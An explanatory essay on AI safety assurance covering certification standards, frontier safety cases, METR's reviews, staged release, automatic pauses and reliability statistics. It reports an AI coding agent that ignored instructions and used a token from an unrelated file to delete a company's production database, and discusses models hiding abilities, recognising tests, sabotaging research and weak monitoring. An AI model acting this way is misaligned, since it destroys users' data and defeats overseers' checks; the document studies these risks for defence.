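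With a camera system that shows pilots where the runway is, for example, the developers would first define the operating envelope, including the range of light, weather, distances and approach angles. They would show that their images cover that range and would set some aside for testing. They would then train the model on the rest, test it on the images they set aside and check that small changes to an image don't produce large changes in the output. Finally, they would confirm that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one they trained.

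Testing an AI under every combination of conditions is a lot of work even for a narrow task. If six conditions matter and each has five settings, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, and testing each with ten images would take 156,250 images. The developers can at least list these combinations, but nobody can do the same for an agent that accepts any request a person can type.

EASA also limits how much may depend on the result. Aviation has five development assurance levels, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe to E for software with no effect on safety. The levels set how rigorous the development must be, but they don't measure a failure rate. When EASA published the second issue of its guidance in March 2024, it did not expect to accept learned components at level A or B until it had more experience, which left C, for failures with "major" effects, as the highest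 level available. The guidance covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing a common process for the aviation industry, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. It starts with models that developers train in advance and then freeze. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 explains how to handle AI within the existing safety standards for cars, and UL 4600 describes what a safety case for a driverless vehicle has to cover.

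| Document | Status | Criticality it allows |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance | Second issue in March 2024, formal specifications proposed in November 2025 | Up to level C, which excludes failures likely to kill |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Still in draft during 2025 | Depends on what regulators accept |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 as a specification, a step short of a full standard | No ceiling of its own |
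| UL 4600 | Third edition in March 2023 | No ceiling, and no fixed pass mark for risk |

The road documents are more permissive. They leave it to the maker to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, even though engineers don't have better evidence about cars. UL 4600 calls for an independent assessment of that argument, and for measurements in service that would show when a claim in it is no longer true. A company could follow UL 4600 and still reach the wrong conclusion about its AI.

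EASA's limit matters more to anyone who wants to trust a learned component with lives. Aviation has the longest experience of certifying software whose failure can kill, and its European regulator was not yet ready to accept a frozen, narrow, carefully tested model in that role. A manufacturer that wants AI to do more would have to give the critical part of the job to a conventional component, as supporters of guards recommend.

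### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, can't list every condition their models will operate under. They have borrowed the safety case but tried other kinds of argument in it.

Britain's AI Security Institute has worked on two of these arguments. In 2024 its researchers helped write a template for an inability argument, which is an argument that a model can't do a certain kind of harm because it lacks the skill. The template starts with the ways someone could use the model in a cyberattack and turns each into tasks for testing the model. The argument doesn't depend on what the model would do if it had the skill, but it no longer holds when a more capable model arrives.

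The institute's researchers sketched a longer-lasting kind of argument in 2025, for an agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. Developers would train the agent through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and the training rewards the more convincing case. The sketch relies on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, success at debate implies that it is mostly honest, it won't become much less honest in use, and its work can tolerate some errors. The second claim depends on unfinished research. Because the fourth allows for some errors, the argument wouldn't support a failure rate of one in a billion even if it succeeded.

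On 20 September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

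OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains which safeguards the company relies on at each stage. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. The reviews examine both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short. During research, OpenAI depends mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't think it can yet rely on alignment (the model behaving as its developers intend) alone to prevent harm.

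That order changes once employees start to use the model. It can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI regards as a large change in risk. Safety then depends more on alignment, along with monitoring and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous requests. Before this step, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and replays records of real programming work to see how the model behaves. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor. For example, a model is easier to catch cheating if it writes in its reasoning that it intends to.

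OpenAI's plan supports both sides of the argument about guards. As long as OpenAI can confine a model, it doesn't trust the model's behaviour. Once the model becomes useful to other people, OpenAI has to trust that behaviour more, because confining the model would remove much of its value.

Anthropic has gone further in writing its argument down. It began with a trial version, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. They rated it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, builds the case about misaligned models from eight claims. They include the following:

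- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects the models' behaviour generally, and that Anthropic hasn't found, is very unlikely.
- If such misalignment exists, Anthropic's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The report also lists what could undermine these claims. The models might have more hidden ability or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. These are defeaters, like those in the hospital's table. But "somewhat likely" is compatible with almost any outcome, so later experience could hardly contradict it as it could the number in the hospital's claim.

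Cotra (2026) objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't yet make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. Even a good score on an alignment test is hard to interpret, because training may have taught the model to do well on that test. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also regard the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as just beginning in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A company can therefore follow the form of a safety case well before anyone knows how to fill in its most important parts.

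### The arithmetic of doubt

Even an excellent safety case might contain a mistake, and for very low failure rates that possibility can matter more than anything in the case itself. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about arguments that particle accelerators couldn't destroy the Earth. The calculation has two terms:

overall failure rate = (chance the argument is sound × failure rate if it is) + (chance it is flawed × failure rate if it is)

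Suppose a safety case concludes that an AI system will fail once in a billion decisions. There is a 5 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the system will fail once in 10,000 decisions. Then:

0.95 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

Doubt about whether the argument is sound contributes five failures per million decisions by itself, which is 5,000 times the target of one in a billion. Even if engineers improved the system so that a sound argument would imply one failure in a trillion, the overall figure would still be about five in a million.

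| Chance that the argument is flawed | Failure rate from the doubt alone | Multiple of a one-in-a-billion target |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 in a million | 5,000 |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 0.001% | 1 in a billion | 1 |

To bring the share of the risk that comes from doubt about its reasoning down to the target, the company would have to be 99.999 percent sure of it, and few people can claim that much confidence in any long argument.

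In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which was supposed to find dangers of this kind. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found the safety case full of errors, and concluded that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years, so they were collecting support for what they already believed.

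Frontier AI has a much shorter record, but it already includes a correction. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic retroactively worsened one of its ratings for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in a classifier. The gap disproved a sub-claim like the one in the last row of the hospital's table, that the safeguards in use are the ones the argument describes.

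An average failure rate of five in a million also hides the pattern of failures, because if the argument is flawed for one copy of a model, it is flawed for all of them. At a billion decisions a day, there would be a 95 percent chance of about one failure a day and a 5 percent chance of 100,000 a day.

The failure rate of one in 10,000 under a flawed argument is a guess, and it can be reduced. If a separate guard stopped all but one in 5,000 of those failures, the rate would drop to one in 50 million, and a 5 percent chance that the argument is flawed would add only one in a billion to the overall failure rate. But the guard must not depend on the flawed argument. A guard based on the same model, or on the same mistaken list of dangers, might miss the failures for the same reason.

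### Reducing the doubt

Defenders of safety cases accept the arithmetic and try to change the numbers in it. One way is to reach the same conclusion by separate routes. Imagine that experience with earlier models suggests a 10 percent chance that a new one is unsafe. A test catches 80 percent of unsafe models and never rejects a safe one. When the new model passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls to:

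(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2%

Passing a second, equally good test lowers the chance to 0.4 percent if its blind spots are unrelated to those of the first, but leaves it at 2.2 percent if they are exactly the same.

In its report, Anthropic concludes from four lines of evidence that undiscovered misalignment is "very unlikely". It rates such misalignment "unlikely" based on earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with deliberately bad training, "somewhat unlikely" based on how it trained the current models, and "unlikely" based on its tests of them. Combining these into a stronger conclusion is reasonable if the four lines of evidence can fail separately. But if models recognise tests and behave better during them, the evidence from earlier models and the evidence from the current tests could both be misleading. Claude also reviewed the risk assessment. It may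 well find gaps that people missed, but its approval can't count as independent evidence because Claude is the system being assessed.

Outside reviewers can find mistakes that are hard for the writers of a safety case to see. METR, which evaluates AI models, has examined several of Anthropic's arguments. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. It found that Anthropic had relied on a survey of model users with too few respondents and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because its own tests and the lack of public reports suggested that the model couldn't do such work. The conclusion was probably true despite the flawed argument, so finding a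 flaw should raise the estimated risk but not settle it.

By August, Anthropic had raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". In October, METR staff reviewed that part of Anthropic's Risk Report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

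This agreement does little to support the view that developers can establish that a model is safe. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims. The conclusion doesn't extend to a stronger model with the same training, and Anthropic aims to build stronger models. Trusting a capable model with someone's life would require the other part of the argument, about how the model behaves when it could do serious harm, and METR's reviewers found that part inadequate.

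The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or block it, though it did neither. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment, which is better than relying on Anthropic's because METR isn't selling the model, but they still can't check the evidence that was removed.

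A company can also make a weaker claim about its agent. Suppose the hospital accepts a limit of one serious error in 100,000 summaries. If doubt about the company's reasoning adds five errors in a million to the estimated risk, it uses up only half of that limit. The company then has to show that, if its reasoning is sound, the agent fails no more than about once in 200,000 summaries, which is far easier than showing a rate of one in a billion. At the accepted limit, a hospital that writes 20,000 summaries a year could expect one serious error every five years. If 5,000 such hospitals used the agent, they could expect 1,000 a year in total, so a weaker claim also limits how widely hospitals should use the agent.

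A claim about the risk from a frontier model should state the date it applies to as well as how large the risk is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risks were low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

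## The case for limiting how fast and how far a failure can spread

Measuring an AI system, guarding it and building a safety case for it are ways to make dangerous failures rarer. Some engineers and safety researchers instead assume that a dangerous failure will eventually get through, and limit beforehand how much harm it can do. They might restrict how many machines an update reaches in its first hour, how many files an agent can delete, or how far a price can fall before trading pauses. Such limits work even if nobody recognises the failure or makes a good decision under pressure.

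The loss from a runaway failure normally depends on how fast the system acts and how long people take to stop it. A fixed limit replaces both:

largest possible loss = actions allowed before a pause × greatest harm of each action

If an agent can pay at most 50 invoices of up to $2,000 each before the next review, it can lose at most $100,000 in that time, no matter how fast it works or how badly it goes wrong. If the company runs 100 copies and gives each its own limit, a shared fault could cost $10 million, so the limit has to apply to all the copies together.

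### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow supplied the theory behind this view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve there stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. They thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

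Perrow traced accidents like this to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers didn't plan and its operators can't immediately see. It is tightly coupled if each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack and no easy way to pause. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department seldom spreads to another before someone fixes it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so its operators can usually tell what is going wrong. In a system with both properties, small failures combine in unexpected ways and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

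An AI agent with access to a company's network fits both descriptions. It can combine its tools in ways that nobody listed, and each action can follow the last within a fraction of a second.

Perrow's main critics studied organisations that had few accidents where many would be expected. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where jets land on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. They credited the low accident rate to constant training, several people watching each step, and a habit of letting whoever knows most take charge at busy moments, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop the landings. If the critics are right, good organisation can make up for complexity and tight coupling.

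Another sociologist, Andrew Hopkins, objected that Perrow's theory explains very few real accidents and that there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling. Perrow accepted that most accidents have more ordinary causes, such as a broken part or poor management.

Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of the American nuclear arsenal. The arsenal had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, but Sagan found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound as an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The danger came from a safety device, as Perrow would have predicted, but an alert officer averted it by driving onto the runway to stop the planes,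 as his critics would have predicted.

The carriers show that people can run dangerous systems well, but their crews learned by repeating much the same landing thousands of times. A company that replaces its AI model every few months has less chance to learn. Even the carriers use fixed limits, such as the rule that a pilot who approaches badly has to go round again. The disagreement is about whether good organisation is enough without such limits, which loosen the coupling.

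### Automatic pauses

On 6 May 2010, a fund company set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 index of American shares, worth about $4.1 billion. The program matched its selling to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes a joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator, on what happened next. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the program sold about 35,000 contracts as the price fell rapidly. By 2:45:28 there were offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

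At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard acts when a chain of automatic orders would move the price by more than six index points, which was then a little over half a percent. Traders can still place, change or cancel orders during a pause, and the market then reopens with an auction, as it does every morning. Duffy (2010), who chaired the company that owns the exchange, told the US Senate that the E-mini reopened at 1056.75 and rose to 1097 within three minutes.

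Five seconds is too short for most human traders to work out what is happening. The pause didn't remove the cause either. The joint report found that the program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices rose. But the pause gave buyers time to return, and the auction set a price from many orders at once rather than from the few that were left. We can't be sure from one recovery that the pause caused it, since prices had fallen far enough to attract buyers anyway. Still, the fall had lasted 13 minutes and ended within seconds of the pause, which is good evidence that the pause helped.

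The pause applied only to the futures, so shares and funds kept trading. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 300 of them traded at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 prices, in more than 20,000 trades. Regulators later also introduced automatic pauses for individual shares.

Owners can put the same kind of limit on AI agents if they can name a quantity that is normally small. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that an agent running on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that pace, a rule that paused the agent after 100 deletions would have stopped it in about a fifth of a second. The rule would also interrupt people who meant to clear out an old archive, but they would only have to confirm the deletion.

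### Release in stages

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a mistake can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers a small configuration file. The file made the software look for a 21st value in a list that had only 20, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals.

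CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected machines that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed again each time they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program gradually, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent configuration files to everyone at once, including customers who had chosen to wait. If it had sent the faulty file to 1 percent of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company would have seen them go offline within minutes and could have stopped the release. After the failure, it promised to release configuration files in stages too.

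Staged release works best for faults that appear quickly and often. If a fault shows itself on a fraction f of machines, the chance that at least one of the first n machines reveals it is:

chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Machines on which the fault appears | Chance of seeing it among 1,000 machines | Chance of seeing it among 30,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
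| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 95% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 3% |

The formula assumes that the first machines resemble the rest and that the fault appears during the trial. A small first stage would have caught CrowdStrike's fault at once, but it would probably have missed one like Knight Capital's, which stayed harmless for years until someone reused an old setting. The first users of an AI model also need to be varied, because a company that tries a new model on its own programmers may learn little about how it responds to a frightened patient.

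Starting small reduces the cost of a failure even when staff are slow to notice it. In the hypothetical company whose agents lost $2,000 a second after a bad update, staff took half an hour to stop them, and the company lost $3.6 million. If only 1 percent of the agents had received the update, the loss over the same half hour would have been $36,000.

Releasing updates in stages delays them, and for security updates delay can be dangerous. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) warned that attackers can study an update to find the weakness it repairs, then attack anyone who has not installed it. She wants banks and their suppliers to install such updates quickly, but she also cites CrowdStrike as a case where the update itself caused the disruption. A supplier can't remove either danger completely, but it can keep the stages short,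 with perhaps 15 minutes at 1 percent of machines and an hour at 10 percent. That would have been enough to catch CrowdStrike's fault, which crashed machines as soon as the update arrived.

### Narrow permissions, undo and separate backups

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's main database in nine seconds. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is a first-hand account by the founder, Crane, written before he knew whether he would get the data back.

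The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a test copy of the system, it ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this, it used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. Railway's system carried out the command without requiring confirmation. The volume turned out to hold both the live database and the backups that Crane could see, so all of them disappeared.

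The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". He wanted the limits built into the systems that agents connect to, where an agent can't ignore them.

Three limits could have reduced the damage, and each would have worked at a different point.

A token with narrower access would have prevented the deletion. Crane wrote that every token gave full access, but Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that narrower tokens existed, though the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, a customer who wanted to change a web address could easily end up with a token that could destroy the business's data.

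A delay before deletion would have made the mistake easy to reverse, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. Abdelwahab sums up the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours when someone deleted them through its website, but not when a program sent the command directly. Within about a week of the mistake, the company had added the same delay for programs (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

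Separate backups saved the data. Railway kept copies elsewhere in case of fire or hardware failure, though the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer. PocketOS recovered its data two days later, according to Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026). Until then Crane had only a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) put the outage at more than 30 hours. A backup that nobody knows how to restore quickly limits the permanent loss but not the disruption, so companies also need to practise restoring their data.

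The deletion took nine seconds, too fast for a person to stop it. Crane's account is therefore strong evidence for limits that work without a person, though it is one case and he had a grievance against both suppliers. Abdelwahab's account confirms the main facts.

Undo works only if someone notices the failure in time. A missing database is obvious, but if an agent changed the address of one customer in every thousand, 48 hours might pass without a complaint, and the company's newer backups would contain the same errors. A company can also hold an outgoing email for ten minutes in case someone needs to cancel it, but some actions, such as giving a patient an urgent injection, can't wait for an undo period.

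### Error budgets

Internet companies already plan for a certain amount of failure. In *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), engineers at Google explained how they set a target for each service and treat the permitted shortfall as a budget:

error budget = (1 − reliability target) × exposure

A service that aims to handle 99.9 percent of requests successfully can fail on a million out of a billion each month. If the target is for uptime instead, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. While some of this error budget remains, developers can release new features, even though these cause most of the trouble. Once they have used it up, they release only urgent repairs until the service is back within its target.

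Developers want to change the service, while the staff who keep it running would rather leave it alone. The budget settles this old argument before a crisis, because both sides agree beforehand on a number that determines when to slow down. The budget also discourages too much caution. A service that never fails may lack new features that its users would have liked better than the last fraction of a percent of reliability.

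This works because the failures are small and roughly interchangeable. When a search fails, the user tries again, and often can't tell whether Google or their own phone connection was at fault. A million failed searches in a month are a nuisance spread over many people.

The same reasoning fails for irreversible harm. A hospital with a 99.99 percent accuracy target would allow 100 errors in a million medicine orders, and making fewer errors in another month wouldn't undo any deaths they caused. The budget also takes effect only after failures have happened. With a 99.9 percent uptime target, PocketOS's outage would have used up nearly three and a half years of allowed downtime before anyone could freeze anything. If the data had been lost permanently, a budget that counted only downtime would not have recorded the loss.

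A company could still use error budgets for agent mistakes that people can correct. The refund shop might let its agent work alone while small mistakes stay within budget, and have it draft decisions for staff again when they exceed it. For payments the shop couldn't recover, or actions that could disclose customers' private data, it would need a fixed limit or a person's approval, because no number of such mistakes would be acceptable.

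### Limits for AI trading agents

Breeden says banks and investment firms now use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but she thinks that could change quickly. She worries that many AI agents might respond to the same event in the same way. If they all sell when prices drop, each sale pushes prices down further and gives the others another reason to sell.

The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements are running experiments in simulated markets to find out which features of an agent's design make it follow other traders. Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets need market-wide safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The Bank of England has not proposed such a rule. It is also looking at whether agents' goals could take account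 of the public interest.

For cyberattacks and failed updates, Breeden raised a different kind of limit, meant to let customers keep paying for things when some institutions fail, perhaps several at once. Regulators might require the most important firms to keep a completely separate fallback system, or to be able to rebuild their main systems quickly from scratch. Or one bank could take over another's basic services during a breakdown, as banks in Ukraine have arranged to do since 2022. She called these "big questions" rather than plans.

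She also said that having a person approve every action an agent takes is probably unrealistic. If she is right, automatic limits will matter more as agents take over more of the work.

### What the limits cost

People use AI agents largely because they are fast, and every limit gives up some of that speed. A bank that holds each payment for a day loses customers who need the money now. But limits needn't slow all actions equally. PocketOS could have let its agent edit test code without delay but required a wait before anything deleted a database. Most work doesn't destroy anything, so limiting the few actions that do can slow an agent very little. The trade-off is much worse when the actions that need to be fast are also the dangerous ones, as in high-speed trading or defence against a cyberattack.

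Competition can also discourage limits. A company that slows its agents down when its rivals don't is at a visible disadvantage every day, in return for protection from a disaster that may never come. On the day of the 2010 crash, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in some falling shares, but brokers could send their orders to other exchanges without that rule. Regulators then imposed the same pauses on every exchange. A platform can also set a limit for all its customers without a regulator. Railway's 48-hour delay protects all its customers from accidental deletions of this kind, including those who would never have asked for it. But no single exchange or platform handles everything AI agents do, so a company determined to run its agents without limits could often still do so.

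The hardest objection is that a pause can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, American share prices fell sharply as the market opened. Under rules already in place, trading in a share or fund stopped automatically for five minutes if its price moved too far too fast. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 of these halts that day, including 1,058 in just 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that investors buy and sell like shares.

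Such a fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it owns because traders profit from any gap. If the fund becomes too cheap, they buy it and sell the shares. That morning they often couldn't, because many of the shares had not started trading and nobody knew exactly what they were worth. When trading in the fund halted, traders couldn't buy it either, and anyone who had just bought it was stuck with the risk of holding it. An economist at ICI, the fund industry's association, said that this process stopped working for some funds and that the market's rules had clearly affected it.

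Funds that had one trading halt usually had more. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds, 90 of which had at least one halt. Only 16 of those had a single halt, while 50 had more than four and one had 11.

The SEC's study also compared three funds that track the S&P 500. One halted twice, and the gap between its buying and selling prices rose to more than 250 times the average in the time between halts. For the other two funds, the gap was about six times its usual size. Options on the halted funds also went longer without firm prices than other options did, even excluding the time when trading had officially stopped. The study was exploratory, and whatever caused the first halt would have disturbed these funds anyway, so it can't show how much of the damage came from the halts. But it suggests that a pause isn't always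 harmless.

A larger pause, for the whole market, would have begun if the S&P 500 index had fallen 7 percent, but it never came. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the summary of an SEC research note, explains that by 9:35 a.m. the NYSE had opened only 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies listed there. The index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest, so it showed a fall of only 5.2 percent, while the largest fund that tracks it had fallen 7.8 percent. An automatic limit removes the need for human judgement during a crisis, but it will not work if the crisis distorts the measurement it depends on.

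Pauses can still be a good idea, but the reopening needs as much planning as the halt. The five-second pause in 2010 covered a whole futures market and ended in an auction that attracted buyers. The 2015 halts stopped trading in hundreds of funds at different times while related markets kept moving, and ICI later asked the exchanges to coordinate how trading resumes. AI agents that depend on one another raise the same problem. If a retailer's limit pauses the agent that orders stock but leaves the sales agent running, the shop will keep selling goods it doesn't have.

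## Whether testing or experience can show a low enough failure rate

All four approaches require evidence that failures are rare. A company needs this evidence about its agent if it measures the agent, or about the guard if it relies on one. A safety case usually rests partly on test results, and even a firm limit on losses doesn't show how often the company will lose the full amount. The most direct evidence comes from running the system many times and counting the failures. Simple arithmetic gives the number of runs needed, which for the strictest targets is far more than anyone can carry out.

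### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose each trial has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n successes and no failures can ask how high p could be before such a clean record became very unlikely. The usual threshold is 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

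highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this a 95 percent upper limit. If the true failure rate were above that limit, fewer than one in 20 test programmes would produce such a clean record.

Showing that a system fails at most once in 10,000 trials therefore takes 30,000 trials without a failure. The limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft is one in a billion hours, and showing that a system meets it takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand machines.

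A single failure during the test raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and a second raises it to 6.3. A company that planned 30,000 runs and saw one failure would need about 47,000 runs in total to support the same limit. If it repairs the fault instead, it has a different system and, strictly speaking, must restart the count from zero.

### The two papers of 1993

Two papers published in 1993 concluded that testing could not establish the low failure rates required of the most critical software. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before failing, and even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years.

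Butler and Finelli also examined whether finding and repairing bugs would give a shortcut. They took data from an experiment with six programs and assumed each would keep improving at the rate seen so far. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent as testers removed the first six bugs. Even so, finding the last bug that kept each program from the target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

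*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why testing improves reliability more and more slowly. In tests of a military-style command and control system, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. By that stage, most of the remaining faults rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

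Littlewood and Strigini then asked what a tester can predict after a perfect run. If the tester knows nothing else about the system, and treats every failure rate as equally plausible beforehand, the answer is:

chance of a further t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is how long the system has run without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten, and the chance of another billion is about one in a million.

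This result agrees with the 3/n limit, though it seems gloomier. The limit is the highest failure rate still plausible after the clean run. A system with that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of repeating the run, while one with a much lower rate would almost certainly repeat it. Averaging over all the rates that could have produced the record gives even odds of another clean run.

Some complex products turn out to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by using very many of them for years. The two researchers wanted to know whether anyone could have justified confidence in the switches beforehand.

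Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that much faster computers let engineers run far more simulated tests than in 1993. With more tests, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulated environment is accurate and whether the program that marks each test as a pass or a failure can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The lowest failure rate anyone can show depends on the system, the evidence available and the money for tests.

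### Adding what engineers already know

Nobody puts an aircraft into service knowing only that it has flown for a while without crashing. Engineers have also examined its design, and conservative Bayesian inference is a way of combining that knowledge with the record. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, starts from the chance P that the software has no faults at all. If it does have a fault, each trial fails with some unknown probability q. Then:

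chance of surviving n trials = P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not. If engineers are 90 percent sure that the software has no faults, it has at least a 90 percent chance of getting through any number of trials without failing, a claim that testing alone could never support.

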